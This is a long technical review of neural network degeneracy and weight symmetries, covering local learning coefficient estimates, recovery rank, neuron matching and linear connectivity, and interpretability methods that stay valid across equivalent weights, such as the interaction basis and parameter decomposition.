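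If noise dominates, Adam divides each weight's average gradient by s, roughly the typical size of that weight's noisy gradient. At rest, the average gradient is then −λsw for an incoming weight and −λsa for an outgoing one. Putting this into the rescaling identity gives

sum of s·w² over incoming weights = sum of s·a² over outgoing weights

AdamW therefore balances squared norms weighted by gradient size. If the incoming gradients are typically half as large as the outgoing ones, |w|² settles at about twice |a|². Someone guessing the scale would need to know the gradient sizes or assume they are similar.

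In experiments, AdamW comes close to ordinary balance. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to recall which of 20 tokens had appeared next to a given token. The imbalance between the value and output matrices fell toward zero whenever weight decay was on, and faster when the decay was stronger. They also trained a language model with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens. With their learning rates and the common decay strength of 0.1, the decay alone would shrink a starting imbalance by a factor of about 80,000, not counting any new imbalance that Adam's steps create.

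For large models, the evidence comes from the weights after training. Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the squared norm of each query coordinate against that of the matching key coordinate, for the first head of each layer in Llama-2-7B and an image transformer. They describe the two as mostly equal and report the same for values and outputs. The plots don't give a typical error, so it is unclear how precisely someone could guess the scale.

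Their second test covers every head. The average of the squared norms of Q and K is never less than the sum of the singular values of QKᵀ, and the two are equal only at balance. They are nearly equal in both models. But this test is insensitive to small departures from balance. If Q and K start balanced, multiplying Q by 1.1 and dividing K by 1.1 raises the average by only 2 percent, although it makes the squared norm of Q 46 percent larger than that of K.

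Weight decay may not be the only cause of the balance. Q and K have the same shape in these models, so if they start with the same variance, their norms are nearly equal before training begins. The theorem also doesn't cover the queries and keys of Llama-2-7B, because rotary encoding puts a rotation between them. For each rotary plane, the argument then shows only that the two query coordinates have the same total squared norm as the two key coordinates. The balance can still be used to guess the scale, whatever caused it.

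The reduction to a rotation also assumes that Q and K have full rank, but strong weight decay can lower their rank by pushing small singular values toward zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured this effect in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The default decay of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of QKᵀ.

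## Measurements of degeneracy in trained networks

A trained network's degeneracy depends on the data and on where training ended. Some measurements examine weights near those of a single trained network, and others compare networks trained separately on the same task.

### Sampling nearby weights

Outside a few special architectures, nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) exactly. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimate that uses only the loss at randomly sampled weights near the trained weights w*. The sampler should visit a weight setting w with probability proportional to

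e^(−b·L(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2)

where L is the training loss, b sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how closely it stays near w*. The estimate is

b × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

For example, suppose b is 1,000 and the loss rises as a sum of 100 squares, one for each direction. If we ignore γ, each square adds 1/(2b), or 0.0005, to the samples' average loss, and together they raise it 0.05 above the minimum. Multiplying by b gives an estimate of 50, so each quadratic direction counts as 1/2. A quartic direction adds half as much to the loss, so it counts as 1/4, and a completely free direction counts as 0. These values match what each kind of direction contributes to the LLC.

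The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), resembles training. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them slightly back toward w* and adds random noise. The loss explodes if the steps are too large, and the sampler stays too close to w* to explore the region if they are too small. If the pull is weak, the weights may move to a point with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. A very strong pull outweighs the gradient of the loss, so the estimate then depends little on the loss's shape.

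The pull also affects which directions count as free. A weight with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature, contributes ½·bh/(bh + γ) to the estimate. With b = 1,000 and γ = 100, the contribution is 0.495 for h = 10, 0.25 for h = 0.1 and 0.005 for h = 0.001. The settings b and γ therefore play a similar role to the tolerance in the effective parameter count.

In Watanabe's theory, b = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. Smaller values are often more convenient because SGLD behaves better with them, as Chen and Murfet note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). But with a smaller b, the samples spread to higher losses, so the estimate measures degeneracy at a looser tolerance.

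### The LLC during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimated LLC through the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. For the language model, they replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives b ≈ 22. They placed a boundary between training stages wherever the LLC curve briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in what each model did.

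The language model first learned which token tends to follow which (steps 0 to 900), then common sequences of three or four tokens (up to step 6,500). Over the third and fourth stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The LLC fell during the third stage, even though the model was starting to form this circuit. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

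In the regression model, the estimated LLC dropped sharply between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. Many gains in the final normalization layer went to zero over the same period. When a gain is zero, every weight that multiplies that coordinate can change without affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop. If so, much of this network's degeneracy arose late in training rather than being built into the architecture.

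Other random seeds gave similar stages, and Hessian statistics did not clearly show the boundaries in the regression model. Still, the researchers looked for behavioral changes after drawing the boundaries, and finding changes this way is weaker evidence than predicting them in advance. They also don't claim to have shown that degeneracy causes the changes. The estimates use the training loss, while the effective parameter count uses the behavioral loss, so doubling the estimates doesn't give that count.

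### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers can test LLC estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices and have no activation functions, because the LLCs of these networks can be calculated exactly. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on networks of the same kind and found them sensitive to the step size. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. A version that adapts the step for each weight, as the RMSProp optimizer does, was accurate over a wider range. Its failures were also easier to detect, because they gave estimates far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights.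 Plain SGLD tended to underestimate the LLC at the most degenerate settings, and the adaptive samplers overestimated it at less degenerate ones.

No proof explains why these samplers work on degenerate losses. Existing proofs usually assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from some point. For a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. Linear networks also lack neurons that switch on and off, so samplers that work on them may not work on ordinary networks.

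For large language models, the true LLC is unknown. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, therefore compared estimates with something they could measure directly: how coarsely they could round a model's weights. A more degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding, because a larger volume of nearby weights works almost as well. They used checkpoints from the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. (A rise of that size cuts the probability given to the correct next token by about 39 percent, on a geometric average.)

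Over much of training, the required number of values rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² = 0.98 for the models in the main comparison. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but weaker than the R² alone would imply, because both quantities rise during training and the fits leave out some checkpoints. The relationship would also still be linear if all the estimates were too low by the same factor, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between estimated and true values. The estimates can therefore rank checkpoints of one model, but they don't yet give a trustworthy count of the free directions in a large language model.

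### Counting the directions that restore a network

Matveev and colleagues count important directions without sampling. They compute the Hessian of the behavioral loss at the trained weights and sort its directions from most to least curved. Then they reset the weights to a reference point, either zero or the starting weights, and restore the trained values one direction at a time. The behavioral recovery rank is the number of directions needed to restore performance to a chosen level.

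Suppose three weights have trained values of 1, 0.01 and 2, the reference point is zero, and the curvatures are 100, 10 and 1. Leaving a weight at zero raises the loss by half its curvature times the square of its trained value, so the increases are 50, 0.0005 and 2. To bring the total remaining increase to 0.1 or less, we have to restore all three weights if we start with the largest curvature, but only two if we start with the largest increase. In a real network each direction mixes many weights, but the counting works the same way.

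The main experiment used a "teacher", a fixed random ReLU network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. "Student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce its outputs from 2,048 examples. Because the teacher had ten hidden neurons, it was known in advance that ten were enough for the task.

Each hidden neuron in a student has 21 parameters: ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. Up to the teacher's width, each added neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions on average, about half the number of its parameters. Beyond that width, each added neuron raised the rank by only 1.7, or 8 percent of that number. Rescaling accounts for only one of the roughly 19 directions per neuron that did not add to the rank. Matveev and colleagues fixed the change of slope at width 10 for this fit, but when they estimated its position from the data, they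 got 9.5, with a 90 percent interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

The flattening depends on the tolerance. When the student had to recover almost all of its performance, the rank kept growing with width, because many directions with small but nonzero curvature began to matter. Vaintrob's objection that real networks may have no clear boundary between flat and steep directions applies here too.

Matveev and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons, including the 784-128-128-10 network with 118,282 parameters. The rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the parameter count, although accuracy hardly changed (96.7 percent at width 64 and 96.9 percent at width 160). They read this as consistent with networks that still use added capacity. The growth could also come from how training spreads its changes over a wider network, and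 the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rank was nevertheless a small fraction of the parameter count. The researchers computed the 12,000 most curved directions, about a tenth of the total at width 128, and used accuracy thresholds up to 92 percent. A linear classifier achieves close to that accuracy, so the result doesn't show how many directions are needed for the last few points. They also did only one training run per width. The 10,000 images, with ten outputs each, can make at most 100,000 directions curved, so at least 18,282 directions at width 128 had zero curvature whatever the network had learned.

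Rescaling neurons leaves the LLC unchanged, but it can change the recovery rank because it alters the curvatures and the order of the directions. The two-neuron networks f and g could therefore have different recovery ranks even though they compute the same function. The Hessian also describes the loss only near the trained weights, and the early steps of the restoration are far from them.

### Why pruning finds less redundancy

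Pruning removes weights or neurons from a trained network, and it offers a more practical test of redundancy. Matveev and colleagues tried three methods without retraining:

- removing the smallest weights
- removing the weights whose loss should change the outputs least, judging by the curvature for each weight separately
- removing whole neurons, each time the one that did the least damage

In the teacher-student experiment, the recovery rank nearly leveled off beyond the teacher's width, but the number of parameters that each of the three pruning methods had to keep continued to grow. Restoring directions in order of cost roughly halved the recovery rank. Compared with this lower rank, all three methods kept more parameters than necessary at every width.

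One explanation is that the redundant directions mix weights from many neurons, so no single weight or neuron is redundant. For example, if two neurons are nearly identical, removing either one changes the output unless the other takes over its outgoing weights. To test how much this compensation matters, Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each removal. The number of parameters kept under neuron removal then stopped growing with width. It still grew for the other two methods, so missing compensation explains only part of the gap.

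The recovery rank isn't a compression method itself. Storing one direction takes as many numbers as storing the whole network.

### Matching the neurons of two networks

We can't tell from the flatness around one network where another training run would end. A tanh network with no redundant neurons has no exactly free directions, but it has n!·2ⁿ equivalent copies in weight space. To check whether two runs reached copies of the same solution, we first have to undo any reordering of their neurons.

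Activation matching does this by running both networks on the same inputs and computing the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the same layer of the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This is an assignment problem, which efficient algorithms solve exactly. Pairing the most similar neurons first can miss the best pairing. Suppose neuron A1 has correlations of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Matching A1 with B1 first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

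When three or more networks are matched in pairs, the matchings may be inconsistent. Matching a neuron from network A to B and then from B to C may lead to a different neuron than matching it directly from A to C. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents a method that avoids this by aligning all the networks to one shared ordering.

Researchers often judge a match between two networks by averaging their weights in varying proportions, which traces the straight line between them in weight space. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected.

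Reordering neurons alone can create a barrier. Swapping the two neurons of f gives a network that computes the same function, but halfway between f and this copy, both neurons have weights (1, 1.5, 3.5). The midpoint network is 7·ReLU(x + 1.5), which returns 45.5 at x = 5, where f returns 28. Undoing the swap removes the barrier because the two networks are then identical.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and coauthors conjectured that separately trained networks are usually linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and coauthors published Git Re-Basin, a set of matching methods for finding such reorderings. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, repeated the comparison on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with eight pairs of networks of each type. Ordinary MNIST networks had a high barrier before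 matching, and matching made the barriers reasonably low in all the architectures they tried.

Matched networks can have different weights even when the barrier between them is low. If 100 pixels are black in every image and there is no weight decay, each run leaves the 12,800 weights from those pixels at their random starting values. These weights differ between runs, but the differences can't raise the loss anywhere on the line.

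Conversely, two networks can have a barrier between them after perfect matching and still compute the same function. For example, the rising neuron of f has weights (3, −1, 2), and its rescaled copy has weights (30, −10, 0.2). Their correlation is 1, but averaging their weights gives (16.5, −5.5, 1.1), a neuron with a slope of 18.15 instead of 6. Linear connectivity is therefore evidence that two solutions are similar, but it does not prove that their weights or functions are equal.

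### Giving neurons fixed places

Some architectures remove permutation symmetry on purpose. One method holds a random selection of weights at fixed values, the same in every training run, so that the neurons in a layer are no longer interchangeable. We might then expect networks from separate runs to put the same features in the same neurons and to be linearly connected without any matching of neurons.

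Bürgin and colleagues found that this depends on the fixed values. When the values were large, the MNIST networks were linearly connected without matching, and the CIFAR-10 networks were to some degree. When the values were all zero, which amounts to deleting connections, the barrier stayed high, and matching lowered it about as well as it did for ordinary networks. The neurons were still interchangeable in practice, even though the exact symmetry was gone.

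They could do so because inputs are correlated. Suppose one pixel is always a tenth as bright as another. A neuron with no connection to the brighter pixel can get the same information from the dimmer one, with a weight ten times as large. Bürgin and colleagues measure how firmly a feature belongs to a neuron by how much larger the weights would have to be for another neuron to compute it. If the difference is small, training may put the feature in either neuron.

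The variety of the data also matters. In networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues varied the number of independent dimensions in synthetic data and averaged pairs of networks without first matching their neurons. The averaged networks were 46.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals for 2 dimensions, 15.7 points for 8 and 6.1 points for 32. With few dimensions, the fixed parts of many neurons act almost identically on the data, so the neurons can swap with little effect.

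For an ordinary network, you can't predict the order of the neurons from the training recipe. If the network has large fixed weights, anyone who knows them could train another network with the same ones and expect similar neurons in the same positions. But large fixed weights also make a network less flexible. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network dominated by its fixed weights can't approximate certain functions well.

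### Distances between recurrent networks

We can also match networks, rather than average them, and measure how far apart their weights remain. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back into themselves at each time step. The networks learned four tasks, such as remembering a value during a delay or keeping track of a position, and those trained on the same task all reached about the same error. Huang and Rajan compared the recurrent weight matrices using a distance that ignores the order of the neurons, and also compared how the activations evolved over time.

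Harder tasks made the activations more alike across runs but the weights less alike. Stronger feature learning, in which training changes the internal features more, had the same two effects. Huang and Rajan suggest that the weights of such networks move further from their random starting values and so end up more spread out. With the strength of feature learning held constant, wider networks were more alike in both activations and weights. Networks trained with a penalty that favors sparse or low-rank weights were also more alike in both.

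The distance accounts for reordering of neurons but apparently not for sign flips, which are also a symmetry of these tanh networks. Flipping one neuron reverses the sign of its recurrent connections to and from every other neuron, so two networks that compute the same function can be far apart by this measure. Part of the reported distance may come from these flips.

The rest may not be degeneracy in the strict sense either. The networks' outputs differed on sequences twice as long as those in training, so the networks had not all learned the same function. Someone who trains a new network on the same task to the same error therefore can't expect it to have the original's weights or to behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

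## Studies of what weights reveal about a network's workings

Suppose someone explains an attention head by saying that the first of its 128 value coordinates records whether a noun is plural. Replacing the value matrix V with VT and the output matrix O with T⁻¹O, where T is any invertible matrix, leaves the head's output the same on every input but may spread that information over all 128 coordinates. The explanation would then be false of the new weights, because it mostly describes the coordinates the network happens to use rather than the computation.

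We can test any reading of a network's weights in this way: substitute equivalent weights, repeat the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Readings that pass the test

The products QKᵀ and VO are the same for all equivalent settings of an ordinary attention head, so statements based on them hold whichever setting the network has. QKᵀ determines which pairs of token vectors get high scores, and VO determines what the head outputs when it attends to a given vector. With rotary encoding, the scores depend instead on the products QRKᵀ, one for each distance between tokens.

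Statements about single neurons, apart from those about a neuron's index or scale, also usually hold across the whole fiber, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the axes. For instance, every member of f's fiber has a neuron that switches on as x rises past 1/3, but which neuron has the larger outgoing weight varies. Neurons that switch on together on the data are an exception, because they can be blended without changing any output on that data.

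The residual stream has no such axes. If a model allows rotations of the stream, a claim that entry 300 stands for some property fails the test. However, rotations preserve relations between directions. Suppose one unit adds the vector (1, 2) to a two-dimensional stream, and a later unit reads the stream with weights (3, 1). Their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so the earlier unit raises the later one's input by 5. Rotating the stream by a quarter turn changes the vectors to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5.

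### Predicting a head's role from its weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, builds a single number from the invariant products of a rotary head. Write G(Δ) for QRKᵀ at distance Δ, so that G(0) = QKᵀ. The number, called ρ, is the average of

‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can process. The double bars mean that we square all the entries of a matrix and add them up. If ρ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all these distances, whatever the tokens.

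For a head that uses one rotary plane, with equal strength in both coordinates, the ratio is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the plane's rotation angle at that distance. The ratio is 0 for no turn, 2 for a quarter turn and 4 for a half turn. Heads that rely on slowly turning planes therefore have a low ρ.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acted as an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The induction scores came from running the model on repeated random sequences, while calculating ρ required no text.

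| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Position of the ten strongest induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The sign makes sense, because an induction head has to match content wherever it occurs. But ρ measures how much position can affect a head's scores, and a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on actual text. A head with a low ρ also isn't necessarily an induction head. ρ can therefore narrow a search for induction heads but can't replace running the model.

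ρ can also change when the network's output does not. For example, adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights the same but can change ρ. Bento expects weight decay to keep such useless components small.

As a first application, Bento used ρ to choose which heads of Mistral-7B to adjust for longer texts. Adjusting all the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37 on short texts. Adjusting only the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. Without a comparison to a random half, it is hard to tell how much of the smaller increase came from choosing heads by ρ rather than from adjusting fewer of them.

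Language models can also read some structure from weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models that predict text one character at a time. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that measurements had identified as copying earlier characters. When asked about the training language, it answered "English" every time, although only one of the three models had learned from English. Claude seems to have identified the copying head from the weights but guessed the language. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts.

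### Hidden activations of equivalent networks

Researchers often study activations instead of weights. For example, they train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect some property from a layer's activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which probes would still work in another model with identical outputs.

If two models give the same scores on every input, their final-layer activations provably differ only by an invertible linear map, or by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) if the scores include biases. The proof assumes that both final layers have the same width d, the activations span all d dimensions, and both output matrices have rank d. If the outputs are only approximately equal, the activations are related by such a map only approximately, with an error that depends on the output matrix.

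A linear probe still works after an invertible linear change of coordinates because its weights can be adjusted to compensate, but a probe restricted to a few coordinates may fail. If a property is stored in the coordinate h₁ alone, a probe that reads only one coordinate can find it. After a 45-degree rotation to new coordinates u and v, h₁ = (u + v)/√2, so the probe must read both. Lee and Kondor confirmed this for quadratic probes. After a change of coordinates, unrestricted probes gave the same scores to machine precision, while probes limited to a few terms failed.

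Another common method measures how similar a network's activations are for different inputs. It takes the dot product of the activations for each pair of inputs and puts the results in a similarity matrix. Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons doesn't change this matrix, so it may seem like a safe basis for comparing networks.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that parameter symmetries can change the similarity matrix of a network's activations. In networks with one hidden layer, the symmetries they consider add, duplicate or rescale a neuron's activations, or reverse these operations, and all three operations can change the matrix.

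Suppose two inputs give the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, which suggests that the network represents the inputs as unrelated. Adding an idle neuron whose activation is 3 on both inputs and whose outgoing weights are zero changes the activations to (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with a dot product of 9 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The network now seems to represent the inputs as almost the same, but its output hasn't changed.

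Theiss and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They constructed larger networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also found networks that computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

These results don't contradict Lee and Kondor's theorem. An XOR network with one output and several hidden neurons has an output matrix of rank 1, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A language model can meet them because it has far more possible tokens than coordinates. Even then, the two models' similarity matrices may differ, since an invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

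Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights removes the ambiguity in the similarity matrix. In a simple ReLU network, it does this by setting an idle neuron's weights to zero, which makes its activations zero too. It also balances the weights of a neuron that computes 4·ReLU(x), making the incoming and outgoing weights 2 each, with squares that add up to 8.

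The neuron could still split into two copies with all four weights equal to √2, since their squares also sum to 8. But the squared activations total 4x² at any positive x, whether they come from the single neuron or from the pair (2x² + 2x²). The similarity matrix is therefore unambiguous even though the weights are not. Each feature now counts in proportion to its contribution to the output, which here is 4.

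A trained network may not be at this minimum, because weight decay may leave some imbalance and training can stop before idle neurons have disappeared. Someone comparing similarity matrices would have to check for both.

### The interaction basis

Minimum norm picks one setting of the weights from many. Bushnaq and colleagues instead describe each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, that are the same whichever setting we start from. This basis removes two of the three sources of freedom they identify (linearly dependent activations and linearly dependent output gradients), but not the freedom to blend ReLU neurons that switch on together.

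Take a layer with two activations, p and q, that are uncorrelated on the data and have mean squares of 4 and 1. Suppose the network's output is p + 2q. The basis takes three steps to construct:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. Drop any direction with no variation and scale the others to a mean square of 1. Here p becomes p′ = p/2, and the output is 2p′ + 2q.
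2. Measure how strongly the output responds to each direction across the data, and rotate the coordinates so that the directions' effects are uncorrelated. The new directions are p′ + q, which determines the output, and p′ − q, which has no effect on it.
3. Drop the directions that have no effect, and scale the rest by the strength of their effect. This leaves one feature, p + 2q.

An equivalent description of the layer could use r = p + q in place of p. The output would then be r + q, with different weights, but the three steps would still give the feature p + 2q. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates leaves the features the same, except possibly for their signs. If several directions have equally strong effects, those directions can also rotate among themselves.

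The derivation has weak points. It assumes that activations and output gradients are statistically independent and that each direction of the Hessian belongs mostly to one layer. The basis also can't have more features than the layer has dimensions, but many researchers think language models store more features than that in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

### Tests on toy networks and language models

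Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a less compute-intensive version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with ordinary principal components, which don't account for how later layers use a direction. A good basis should have few irrelevant directions and few interactions between the features of neighboring layers. To count the interactions that mattered, they removed as many as possible, weakest first, while keeping performance close to the original.

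The local basis improved on principal components most clearly in small networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. It needed fewer interactions in every layer and every training run, and 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough in the example the researchers examined most closely. It also put most of the distinction between animals and vehicles into a single direction per layer, while principal components spread it over several. When the researchers used the true label to correct the value along this direction, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which supports their interpretation of the direction. However, these networks are poor classifiers, only somewhat better than a linear model of the pixels.

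Results were mixed for five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, the researchers counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components and 3 in the local basis, over all five models. The local basis needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. Its features weren't consistently easier to interpret.

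On GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers, the method added little. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but so did the first principal components. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. With either the local basis or principal components, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and the difference between the two bases was small and noisy. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the local basis consistently needed fewer interactions than principal components did, possibly because the model is smaller or because the researchers could use a larger dataset.

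Coordinates that pass the substitution test can still be hard to understand. Superposition is one possible reason, because a basis with at most one feature per dimension would have to combine several overlapping features in each direction. The tests don't show whether superposition caused the method to fail on language models.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The interaction basis drops only directions that have no effect on any of the data, but a direction can have no effect on some inputs and be important on others. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, argue that if a network is highly degenerate on its whole training set, it is probably even more degenerate on each subset.

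*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. This knowledge may involve many neurons in several layers, but the paper argues that it corresponds to a single direction in weight space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact. On other inputs, removing the direction entirely should have no effect.

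The network f has such directions. We can write its weights as a sum of two parts:

(3, −1, 2, −1, 4, 5) = (3, −1, 2, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, −1, 4, 5)

At x = 5, only the rising neuron is on, so removing the falling neuron's part leaves the output at 28. At x = 0, only the falling neuron is on, so we can remove the rising neuron's part without changing the output. At x = 2, both parts affect the output. In a real network, the parts may not correspond to individual neurons, so a method has to search for them.

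Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network, that must add up to the original weights. Only a few components should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

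A good decomposition of a network's weights into components stays good when neurons are reordered or rescaled, because we can apply the same change to every component. The components still add up to the new weights, keep their ranks and can be removed on the same inputs. But Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) penalizes the matrices' singular values as a stand-in for rank, and rescaling changes those values. Two equivalent networks could therefore get different decompositions.

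Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose parts they knew in advance. One network stored five features in two dimensions, so standard matrix methods could find at most two components. APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity of 0.998), but they were about 11 percent too small. Training was unreliable at this size, and they had to adjust the method. A network with 40 features in 10 dimensions gave similar results, with components about 6 percent too small.

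Another network approximated 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, and removing half of the components usually changed the output only slightly when all of those removed were unrelated to the current input. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them changed the output more for inputs that used that function. This overlap was more common when the neurons were divided between two layers.

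### From toy networks to a language model

Each APD component takes as much memory as the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces these large components with rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices. Each piece reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction, and a matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. Pieces that tend to be active together can then be grouped into larger components.

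Chrisman and colleagues developed a related method that decomposes gradients instead of weights. It searches for directions in weight space that strongly affect the outputs for some inputs but hardly affect the outputs for others. On the network with five features in two dimensions, it recovered directions nearly parallel to the true ones, though it reconstructed the gradients with an error of 19 percent.

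In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that represent input tokens and score output tokens. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has a stricter test for which pieces are unused on a given input. Removing these pieces wholly or partly, in any combination, should not change the output much.

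The stricter test matters when pieces cancel. Suppose we add two neurons to f that contribute 7·ReLU(x + 1) and −7·ReLU(x + 1). Removing both leaves the output the same, so a test that removes all the pieces thought to be unused at once would count both as unused. Removing only one changes the output by 7·(x + 1) for every x above −1, so VPD would count both as used. Since nobody can try every combination, VPD tries random ones and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

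The decomposition contained 9,972 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2 percent, at each position in a text. In attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head isn't always the natural unit of explanation. The researchers also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts words for emotions.

The reconstruction is less accurate than the original model, which had a loss of 2.71. Weighting each piece by its estimated importance on the current input gave a loss of 2.99, about what the original had reached after 9 percent of its training. Many unused pieces together can also do great damage in certain combinations. The researchers searched for such combinations and measured the KL divergence, or how far two sets of probabilities differ, between the altered and original predictions. It was 0.83 after 20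 steps of searching and 25 after 160, which means the predictions had broken down. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. Still, calling a piece unused means only that it has little effect in typical combinations.

Parameter decomposition also depends on different inputs using different parts of the network. If every x in the data lay between 1/3 and 4, both neurons of f would always be on, and no input would let us remove either one. In the discussion of the post *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, one commenter expects the problem to become much more manageable when the circuits aren't in use nearly all the time. In theory, VPD should then be able to separate them, but the commenter isn't sure it always can in practice.

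### Several explanations of the same weights

Choosing better coordinates or parts can remove the ambiguity caused by equivalent weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a different ambiguity, which remains even when the weights are fully known. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that met the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability.

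One study first searched a small XOR network for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else has been removed. It found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, it then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations and together compute XOR. It found 45,543 such readings, or about 536 per circuit on average.

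A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If we count activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if we count only those above 1.5, it computes AND. Even exact weights don't determine where to put the threshold.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, including when those steps were altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. When they repeated the experiments with two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

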